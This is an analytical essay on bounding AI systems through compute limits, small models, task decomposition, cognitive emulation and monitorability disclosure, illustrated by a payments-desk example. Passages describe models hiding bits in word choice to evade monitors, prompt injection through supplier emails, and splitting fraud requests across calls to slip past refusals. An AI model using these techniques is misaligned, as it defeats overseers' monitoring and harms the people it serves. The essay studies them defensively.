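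He also objects that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that it would be easy to deliberately worsen a model's score on a known set of text.

Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. His evidence, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), is that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has signs that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes from Kaplan's post that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They would then move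 faster once the limit rose.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than the exchange makes them look. But the o3 figures show that Kaplan is right that perplexity can't serve as a cap by itself. A low loss could still trigger stricter testing, since it is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is safe to leave untested.

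### A small model on the payments desk

Suppose the desk replaces its large model with a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on the company's own computer. The smaller model should be much less likely to work out an elaborate fraud in a single call without writing anything down, although the company still has to test this. It also has less information about how banks detect fraud. Because the model runs locally, suppliers' emails stay within the company.

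A small model will probably make more ordinary errors. It is more likely to read 1.250 (meaning 1,250) as 1.25, misread an invoice in Estonian, or accept a claim that the head of finance has approved a payment. Comparing the amount with the purchase order catches most misreadings, because a wrong figure rarely matches. It doesn't help when the model wrongly accepts a convincing invoice for an open order.

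The small model's errors may cost more than it saves. If the large model costs two cents an email and misreads 2 in 1,000, while the small one costs a tenth of a cent and misreads 20, then at 1,000 emails a day the small model saves the company €19 but makes 18 more errors. A clerk needs an hour and a half to sort these out, at five minutes each. At such a low volume, privacy is a better reason than cost to choose the small model.

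The desk could have the small model read every email and the large one handle the difficult ones. Ordinary code should decide which emails are difficult, for instance those with an invoice that differs from its order or exceeds €1,000. If the small model decided, a fraudster could avoid the large model by writing an invoice that looked easy.

The company should also approve a specific model rather than a maximum size. A rule allowing "any model up to 3 billion parameters" would let a software supplier install a far more capable model next year. A stored copy of the approved weights doesn't change, so the staff's tests on last month's invoices remain valid until the prompt, the tools or the kind of incoming mail changes.

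## Splitting a task into many small calls

A small model that fails at a long task may still be reliable enough for one part of it. Decomposition limits how much of the task each call handles. A call that only reads the amount on an invoice needs little text, knowledge or reasoning, so a developer can set the other limits tightly too. But someone has to find a way to split the task, and each call has to work from whatever the others pass on.

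### The basic algorithm

In its general form, decomposition repeats one procedure at every level:

```
solve(question):
    reply = model(question)
    if reply is an answer:
        return reply
    results = [solve(q) for each subquestion q in reply]
    return model(question, results)
```

The model reads a question and either answers it or writes subquestions. The scaffold sends each subquestion to a new call, which reads only that subquestion and may split it again. Another call then reads the results and answers the original question. The scaffold needs a limit on the number of levels, because splitting every question into ten produces 10,000 calls at the fourth level.

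The idea goes back to a thought experiment that Christiano described in 2016 and named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies. Iterated amplification is meant to approximate this ideal. Christiano did not know whether systems built this way would be as capable as systems trained by other methods.

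The research organisation Ought studied the same idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical person who has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. The copies add 25 hours of work, and if each had 100 copies of its own, those would add another 2,500 hours. Nobody would work for more than 15 minutes, and most would not know the original question. Ought was interested in this because people can record many examples of short, explicit tasks, and a model can learn to imitate them.

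### Ought's experiments with people

Ought first tried the method on people. Evans, one of the researchers, explained that the experiments used no machine learning and aimed to test whether iterated amplification and related plans were viable.

In late 2018, programmers took turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before handing the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that the groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document and needed the whole ten minutes to read it. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organiser thought the results showed little about factored cognition in general, since the difficulty could have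 come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a more controlled test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

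Judges who saw a claim with no argument guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best scoring rule, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results. Three other rules were 55%, 59% and 67% accurate, and calling every claim false would have been 51% accurate. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Judges with very little context could detect some bad arguments, but not reliably.

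### Does splitting make reasoning more faithful?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting helps. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three methods:

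- With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one call.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them, still in one call.
- With factored decomposition, a separate call answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call read all the answers.

For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, factored decomposition uses one call to find when The Shins formed (1996), another to find when Paramore formed (2004), and a third to compare the two years.

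The researchers measured faithfulness in several ways. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They had the model insert a mistake into one step, continue from there and answer again. They also added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, so a reader could not see what had caused any loss of accuracy.

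| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the complete reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful on all three tests but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The test with inserted mistakes is the weakest evidence, because a model that noticed and corrected a mistake would look unfaithful. The suggestion test is easier to interpret. Writing subquestions in a single call made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion, so the improvement must come from the separate contexts. A call that looks up when a band formed doesn't include the user's opinion, but the final call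 does, which may explain why the suggestion still had some effect.

The model is old, so the sizes of these effects have probably changed. The protection from separate contexts should last, since it depends on what each call reads. But it works only if the model can write good subquestions. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing them.

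### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test of splitting so far uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Earlier tests asked models to write out the whole solution in one reply, and the models failed once there were more than five or six disks.

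Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning. Their system worked as follows:

1. Each call makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The call returns the next move and the new positions, which code copies into the next prompt.
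2. The software discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
3. Several calls get the same prompt, and the software counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.

Discarding bad replies was more useful than repairing them. The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 for replies of normal length to about one in ten for replies longer than about 700 tokens. Badly formatted replies were also more likely to contain wrong moves. When the software repaired the format and kept the answer, more steps began with two wrong votes. Constrained decoding would have had a similar drawback here, because forcing every reply into a valid format removes a warning that the answer may be wrong.

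### Why voting works

Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, and every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, since a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are spread over several answers. The vote ends when either answer leads by k votes.

Take any series of replies that ends with the correct answer ahead. If it contains w wrong replies, it must contain w + k correct ones, and its probability is

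p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w

Now swap every correct reply for a wrong one and the reverse. This gives a series in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w × (1−p)^(w+k)

The first probability is (p/(1−p))^k times the second, whatever the value of w. Every winning series has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chance that the correct answer wins is also (p/(1−p))^k times the chance that it loses. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

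P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For n steps, the chance that all are right is this number to the power n. With p = 0.99 and a million steps, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

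Voting takes few calls when single replies are reliable. If each reply is correct with probability p, reaching a lead of k votes takes about k/(2p−1) calls. At p = 0.99, raising the required lead from 3 to 4 increases the average from 3.1 calls per step to 4.1. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, which is enough for a task about 99 times as long. GPT-4.1 mini made only about one error in 1,000, and at that rate a lead of 3 gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake.

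Voting works only if each call handles a small part of the task. If one call made 1,000 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about one reply in 23,000 would get them all right, and the software would need an enormous number of replies before any two agreed. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

### What the calculation assumes

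The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer on one attempt doesn't make a wrong answer on the next more likely. This held fairly well in the puzzle. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

If the model is more likely to be wrong than right on some step, voting makes the result worse. With p = 0.4, a single reply is right 40% of the time, but a vote is right only 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4. On the payments desk, suppose the model wrongly approves a particular false invoice on 2% of attempts. A vote with k = 3 reduces this to about one in 118,000. But if a fraudster finds wording that fools the model on 60% of attempts, the same vote raises the chance of approval to 77%. Voting removes random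 mistakes but does not protect against a good deception. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote so that one unlucky phrasing does not affect them all, but this would not help against a convincing forgery.

The experiment also depends on somebody already knowing how to split the task. The prompt contained the strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out long instructions, not whether it could devise them. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version in which models propose ways to split the task and vote on them.

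### What gets lost between calls

The puzzle is unusually easy to split because the positions of the disks give all the information the next call needs. In most work, each call has to select which information to pass on and will omit some of it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, show why a team of calls is at a disadvantage when some of them don't see the full context. Suppose one call has the full context and a second sees only a message written from it. A single call with the full context could write the same message for itself and work from that, so at its best it does at least as well as the two calls. This reasoning relies on models using a long context perfectly. They don't, so a good split can still do better when the context is long or full of irrelevant text.

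One set of experiments gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require several linked facts. A single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a pair that debated and 37.6% for a team that worked through the question in sequence. With only 100 tokens, too few for any system to reason much, the debating pair averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%.

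Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as

gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ

M is everything in one call's context, and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is the amount of information in M that m leaves out, and Δ is the part of that information the next call needed. The factor β is larger for more capable models, which can find what they need in a cluttered context and so lose more when information is missing. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real supplier email, but the formula fits the pattern in 18 comparisons across five benchmarks. Splitting helped when the messages kept nearly everything that mattered, especially with weaker models, but it helped less or hurt performance when they lost something important, especially with stronger models.

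This suggests that splitting will help accuracy less as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, to 70.0% worse on planning in a game, where each move depends on the one before. On average, teams helped when a single agent solved fewer than about 45% of tasks and hurt performance above that. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance. Teams also amplified errors, by 17.2 times when agents worked separately with nobody checking their results and by 4.4 times when they worked under a coordinator.

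Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that figure in a setting close to the payments desk: simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, under a written policy. In the team, one agent talked to the customer and made plans, another had sole access to the database, and a third advised on the policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with six fairly small models, the team scored on average 28 points lower than a single agent. It did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

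The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which a separate policy adviser might have been expected to prevent. In *Concordat*, code prevented every unconfirmed change by withholding the tools until the customer agreed. Giving agents separate roles is a soft limit if any of them can still persuade the one with the tools to act.

Part of the team's poor result came from its design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. A better design might improve the result, but Yu and colleagues' formula describes losses of this kind.

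### Letting the model choose the split

Developers have to plan the splits above in advance. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose the splits instead. The scaffold stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length, a short opening extract and instructions for reading the rest. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls, in a loop if necessary. The results go into other variables, and the model sees only a shortened version of anything it prints. The run ends when the model stores a final answer.

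*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design that uses a stack of local contexts. The model opens a new context for each subproblem, reads only that context while solving the subproblem, and passes only the answer back to the context below.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a single GPT-5 call. In the version that made further calls, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5 mini read the pieces. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task.

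| Task | What the answer depends on | Single call | Code, no further calls | Code and further calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of software | A few files | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | Several documents | 0 (text too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Counting and sorting entries | Nearly every line | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
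| Comparing pairs of entries | Nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the software and research questions, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code. Further calls made a larger difference when the model had to understand nearly every line, which code that looks for keywords cannot do. Some texts exceeded the single call's limit, so the comparison is weak evidence about short inputs. The median run cost less than a single call, but costs varied widely, and a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer raised the average above the cost of a single call.

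The benefit of splitting a task depends on how the model splits it. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive system raised GPT-5.2's score in chess from 36.6% to 93.0%, but lowered it in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. With hints on how to split the problems, the system scored 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, both better than the single call. Letting calls split their work again helped GPT-5 on the hardest comparison task. It often hurt Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more programming errors, because the errors added up over the extra calls.

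Splitting the task also does not bound a recursive system of this kind, because the model writes the code that decides what each call reads and how many calls to make. Zhang and colleagues leave guardrails and runaway costs to later work. To bound the system, the scaffold would have to limit the number of calls, the levels of recursion and the text each call may open.

### Tasks that resist splitting

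Ought's work with film reviews shows that evidence can be too scattered across a text to split into short pieces. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Anybody who read the whole review could tell they were adults, partly because one character had finished college, but no short quotation made this clear. Irony caused the same problem, as did praise that a reviewer implied over a whole paragraph but never stated. Wei Dai's translation example is similar, because a bilingual reader draws on the whole sentence.

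It is also hard to notice that something is missing when one sees only a part. In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

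Other tasks have parts that depend too closely on each other to split well. Every team design that Kim and colleagues tried did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in the game. In the relay experiment, finding a bug usually required a player to understand both the problem and the code, so nobody could hand it over as a small job. Splitting such a task is possible in principle if each call passes on everything, but then the last call needs as much input as a single call would have.

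Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split, or where finding the split takes too much computation. A payments desk is more likely to face a fraud that no single email reveals. If invoices above €1,000 go to a stronger model, a dishonest supplier might send twelve for €950 in one week. Each invoice looks ordinary on its own, so a call that reads one email would miss the fraud. Code that adds up each supplier's invoices would catch it, but only if somebody thought to include that check beforehand.

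### The payments desk in five calls

The desk's work divides fairly well, because most of what one stage needs from another fits into a few fields.

| Call | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The text of one email | The type of message, order number, amount, currency and item descriptions |
| Match | The order number, amount and currency, and the supplier's open orders | One order from the list, or "none" |
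| Check | The item descriptions on the invoice and on the order | "Same", "different" or "unclear" |
| Decide | The amounts, the delivery status and the results of Match and Check | "Pay", "hold" or "ask" |
| Draft | The decision, a reason chosen from a list and the order number | A short message for a clerk to review and send |

Only Extract and Check read words that the supplier wrote, so a hidden instruction can distort their answers but never reaches Decide. Splitting the task this finely also shows where a model isn't needed. Code can match an invoice to its order if the invoice quotes a valid order number, and a table of rules could replace Decide because Decide receives only fixed fields.

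The desk can use voting where answers are easy to compare. Suppose the small model misreads 20 amounts a day in 1,000 emails. If errors were independent, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would reduce this to fewer than one a day. It would take about twice as many Extract calls, which adds roughly €1 a day at a tenth of a cent each. But a model that reads 1.250 as 1.25 may do so on most attempts, and then the wrong amount would win the vote. Comparing the amount with the purchase order is still the better defence. The software should also stop after perhaps five votes without a winner and send the email to a person. Voting does not suit Draft, since two good messages rarely use the same words.

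Information that has no field still gets lost, such as a supplier's passing remark that half the order is on a lorry. The desk can recover some of this by adding a yes-or-no field where Extract marks whether the email contains anything the other fields leave out. Emails marked "yes" go to a clerk. An attacker could force a "no", but the desk would be no worse off than without the field.

Before adopting the five calls, the company should test them on last month's emails against a single call that reads the email, the order and the delivery record and answers "pay", "hold" or "ask". Yang and Shi's results suggest that the single call may well be more accurate with a strong model. If it is, the company would have to decide how many extra errors it will accept to keep suppliers' words out of the decision.

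## Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

The company can test each of the desk's five calls separately, but what it learns about each call may not hold for all of them together. Some limits carry over. If no single call can supply a bank account number, thousands of calls can't either. But payments add up, so the desk needs a daily cap as well as a cap on each payment. Small failure rates add up too. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others, then 5,000 calls a day give an 84% chance of at least one such failure within a year. Some harms appear only when the results of many calls are combined.

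### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023, Conjecture, then led by its co-founder Connor Leahy, proposed cognitive emulation, or CoEm, an ambitious plan for building a bounded whole. The goal was an AI system that could do roughly what people can do and no more. Conjecture thought it would be far simpler to build a system with predictable limits than one that could safely pursue human interests without supervision.

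Developers would assemble the system from components they understood, and it would solve problems by steps like those a person takes. A chess program built this way should play well for the same reasons that people do. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how, which includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. A useful system would need some Magic, but developers would use as little as possible and record where they had used it. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code that could access memory unsafely, so everybody knows where to look for that kind of error.

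Conjecture chose human ability as the limit because laws and institutions assume it. Under its proposed test, any organisation that relies on people should be able to replace some of them with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how it behaves. The proposal assumed that societies have long experience of what people can do and how they fail, not that people are naturally good. It did not claim to prevent misuse, and a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

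Conjecture published few technical details because it thought that other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked for basic information, such as an example experiment and an explanation of how to reduce the amount of Magic. Conjecture promised answers within a couple of weeks, but a commenter later asked whether they were still coming.

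The programme gradually turned towards ordinary software. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, as components of automated workflows. By December 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in Leahy and Alfour's *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024). The first four were better infrastructure, a programming language for working with models, methods for combining many small programs, and a way to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time while checking what it learns. They also wanted to train models on general patterns before any facts, but could not afford to. The roadmap described much of the later work as speculative. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close, and he moved to ControlAI, a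 group that campaigns against superintelligence. The central claim therefore remains largely untested.

### The argument in steps

Developers can use the reasoning behind cognitive emulation without adopting the whole programme. Applied to a system of many calls, it runs as follows:

1. Each call is too limited to plan serious harm on its own.
2. The calls share information only through messages that people can read.
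3. The scaffold adds no dangerous ability.
4. Therefore the system cannot plan serious harm unless the plan appears in messages that people can read.

Even if every step of the argument is right, the conclusion applies only to planned harm. It also shows only that people could read the plan, which doesn't help unless someone does.

### When no call sees the whole

GPT-6 Astra's half-hour or so of unwritten reasoning already makes it harder to claim that a call is too limited to plan anything. Even if the claim is true of the model the desk uses, the weakness of the calls is poor evidence that the system is weak, because tasks are split so that a system can do work none of its calls could do alone. Meyerson and colleagues got a million correct moves in a row from a small model that made about one mistake in a thousand. Whether the system is safe depends mainly on what passes between the calls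 and what the scaffold can do.

A system can also do harm that was not planned in any call or in the messages between calls. Suppose a small supplier's software rounds tax differently from the company's, making each of its invoices one cent too high. The desk's rules require it to hold any invoice that differs from its order. Each decision follows the rules and delays one modest payment, but if the desk holds 40 invoices in a row, the supplier may be unable to pay its staff.

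Splitting a task also makes it easier for a person to misuse a system. A dishonest employee could use one call to find out which suppliers send the largest invoices, a second to draft a polite notice of changed bank details, and a third to find out when the finance manager is on holiday. Each request is ordinary office work, but together the answers are most of what a fraudster needs. A model trained to refuse to help with fraud might well refuse if one call contained all three requests. When the requests go to separate calls, no single call contains a reason to refuse, so splitting the task can remove a soft limit that a single large call would have had.

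Giving every call more context would restore some of that protection, but it would also expose every call to more hostile text. A better arrangement is to add one call that sees more of the work but can do very little. On the payments desk, a reviewing call could read a daily table of suppliers, amounts and decisions, with no text from any email, and answer only "continue" or "stop and ask a person". It might notice the 40 held invoices. At worst, a mistake would interrupt the work or miss a problem that the desk would have missed anyway. To catch the dishonest employee, a similar call would have to review each person's requests together.

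### Hidden information in readable messages

A message that people can read may still carry hidden information. For example, a model can encode ten bits by choosing between two synonyms in each of ten places. The next call could decode them if both calls used the same model and that model had learned the code, perhaps in training.

Paraphrasing is one defence. A separate model rewrites each message in its own words, and the next call sees only the new version. If the original said "large" and the paraphraser chooses between "large" and "big" at random, the word no longer reveals anything about the sender's choice. But paraphrasers often keep the original word. If the paraphraser switches each choice independently with probability e, each place can carry at most

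C = 1 + e log2 e + (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

bits. The following table applies this formula to messages with ten such places.

| How often the paraphraser switches the word | Most bits per message | Most bits per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10% of the time | 5.3 | 5,310 |
| 40% of the time | 0.29 | 290 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |

A paraphraser that switches 40% of the words removes about 97% of the hidden capacity. The remaining 290 bits can still encode five card numbers, though the sender would have to spread them over many messages.

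Paraphrasing can remove only information hidden in a message's wording. A faithful paraphrase keeps the content, which can also hold a code. If a message lists four suppliers and their order doesn't matter, the sender can encode about 4.6 bits by choosing one of the 24 possible orders. Software can remove this code by sorting the names alphabetically. It is harder to remove a code based on which of several true facts the sender mentions. The paraphraser should be a different model from the sender, since a copy of the sender might recognise the code and preserve it.

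A paraphraser can introduce errors, such as turning "at least €4,900" into "about €4,900". It is safer for code to copy figures and names and for the paraphraser to rewrite only the words between them. Paraphrasing also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an accurate rewording of "trust all mail from this sender" still passes the same instruction to the next call. Fixed fields are better than paraphrased prose where they can hold everything the next call needs.

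Redwood Research describes a model that converts its internal state into a long block of words and then converts the words back into an internal state for the next step. If the conversion lost almost nothing, the system could reason at length in a form that people couldn't follow, even though each step passed through text. Under Redwood's rule for NLS depth, such text therefore counts as unreadable. Paraphrasing would probably disrupt this code too.

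Even when messages are honest and clear, someone has to read them. At ten seconds each, 5,000 messages a day would take a person almost 14 hours, and a random 5% would take about 42 minutes. If a scheme left traces in 20 messages, that sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but the reader would still have to recognise it. This is another reason to prefer fixed fields, which code can check in full.

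### What the scaffold adds

Leahy and Alfour give a good example of a scaffold that adds ability. In Voyager, a research system, GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. The system saves each skill that works, and later skills can use earlier ones. The system learns to do harder things although the model never changes. Leahy and Alfour imagine a version that controls the mouse and keyboard of an ordinary computer, and say that by default there would be "no bound on what such a system might learn or do".

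They think developers could add a bound fairly easily, because the skills are short programs that people can read. A person could check each program before it runs, watch it and pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards, and software could reject any program that was too complicated. But Voyager's own library shows how this can go wrong. Its early skills had sensible names such as "craftChest", but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely", narrow skills that a few general ones could have replaced. A hundred skills form 4,950 pairs, and a reviewer who approved each skill separately would not have checked what any pair could do together.

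This kind of growth also makes a system's future hard to predict. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* compares this to understanding a two-year-old's brain, which would show what the child can do today but not what the child will be able to do at 30.

Tools can add even more ability than saved skills. A model that can run code can write a ten-line program that performs a billion steps in sequence, far more than the network could do in one pass. Redwood Research does not count a computer that a model reaches through tools as part of the AI system, so these steps do not increase the model's measured depth. People can read the program, but they may not be able to understand what it produces. For instance, the program could train a small neural network on old invoices, and its weights would be as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

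Memory can become unreadable too. Some experimental systems use test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights while the model works on a task. Later steps can then use information from earlier ones without any of it appearing in a message. Redwood counts this as increasing opaque depth, although it accepts that some simple forms may be fairly harmless.

Finally, a scaffold can run many copies of a model at high speed. A reader of the cognitive emulation proposal asked whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the human range. If 1,000 copies each work at ten times human speed without stopping, together they do 240,000 hours of work a day, as much as 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Each copy might pass Conjecture's replacement test, but the group could do as much work as a large company. Other critics of the proposal pointed out that large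 companies don't always behave safely, and gave the example of AI companies racing one another despite the risks they acknowledge.

So a scaffold adds little ability if it runs a fixed sequence of calls, keeps no memory except a few checked fields and has no tool for running code. The five-call payments desk fits this description, but a general-purpose agent does not, because it chooses its own steps, saves notes and writes programs.

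### Bounds as settings

A bound applies whatever the model's goals are, but the people who control the system can loosen it. Leahy acknowledged this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He expected that someone could easily make a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent by changing variables. He said the argument for its safety would then fail and people would die.

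Critics asked how such a system would be safer than an ordinary opaque model that was kept secure. Leahy planned for Conjecture to secure its systems with the help of governments, use them to create great economic value, and trade with anyone who agreed not to build more dangerous AI. The critics replied that other developers would not have to steal the system, because seeing that the design worked might be enough to make them build their own version without the same limits.

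Bounds are still useful despite this concession, because most of the payments desk's limits exist to stop suppliers, fraudsters and the model itself, none of which can change the settings. The greater danger is that the company loosens the limits a little at a time. At the end of a busy quarter, a manager might raise the limit for automatic payments from €10,000 to €50,000. A developer might then add a notes file to give the model a record of discounts, and later a tool for running code to check complicated invoices. Each change has a good reason, but the original tests no longer describe the system in use. The company can reduce this risk by keeping all the limits in one file, requiring a second person to approve any change, and repeating the tests afterwards.

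### Competition from unbounded systems

Developers also have a reason to loosen bounds if systems without them do better work. Conjecture admitted that cognitive emulation, its path to advanced AI, would be slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue depended on a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and in some ways simpler. Critics added that researchers had spent decades trying to build AI from parts they understood, and made much faster progress once they gave up that approach.

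The evidence on present systems is mixed. In *Concordat*, withholding the tools until a customer agreed barely reduced performance, but in other tests, planning before seeing the data and splitting the work between agents substantially lowered success rates. Competition will therefore probably create little pressure to remove limits on tools and payments that have so little effect, but it will create much more pressure to remove limits on what a model reads or how it reasons.

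Leahy addressed this problem in an online discussion of the programme. A questioner pointed out that developers often make a system harder to understand to make it more capable, and that this would probably happen to cognitive emulation too. Leahy replied that anyone who did so would no longer be following the programme, and that choosing to pursue capabilities nobody can understand is a political decision and so a matter for governance. The questioner thought governance was a bad thing to rely on here, because the line between understandable and opaque systems is vague and the incentive to cross it is huge. The plan would work only if understandable systems turned out to be nearly competitive and governments also decided that understanding was worth a delay.

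The questioner's point about the vague line is strong, because a government can't easily limit the amount of Magic in a system without a unit for measuring it. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's loops had the same difficulty, since outsiders had no published figure for the model's depth that could settle it. Rules about opaque reasoning would need a figure that outsiders could check.

### Disclosing how much reasoning is unreadable

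Industry support for such limits is cautious. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers test monitorability once standard evaluations exist and report the results as appropriate. Until other methods of examining a model give similar insight, the brief also prefers, "all else equal", architectures that have to write out long reasoning. That condition makes this weak advice for a developer whose looped model performs better. The brief does not recommend that companies publish the chains of thought themselves, because outside pressure could lead developers to tidy up the reasoning.

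Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for much more. It appeared a week after Astra's system card and calls on AI companies to publish three things:

- The range of opaque serial depth across their models, and information about whether agents communicate or store memories in unreadable form.
- Their evidence on how monitorable the models are, which outside experts would check with full access to the results and add to with experiments of their own.
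- A policy that identifies the designs they think could reduce monitorability, states what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and explains how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development. Outside checkers could interview employees and would not need to see the secret design. Employees would also have a way to alert the checkers to false figures.

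Regularly published figures would make it easy to see when a limit had been loosened. Depth in ordinary models has grown by about 22% a year, or roughly 10% in six months. If a company's next report showed that depth had doubled, outsiders would know that something other than normal growth had happened, even if the company didn't say what.

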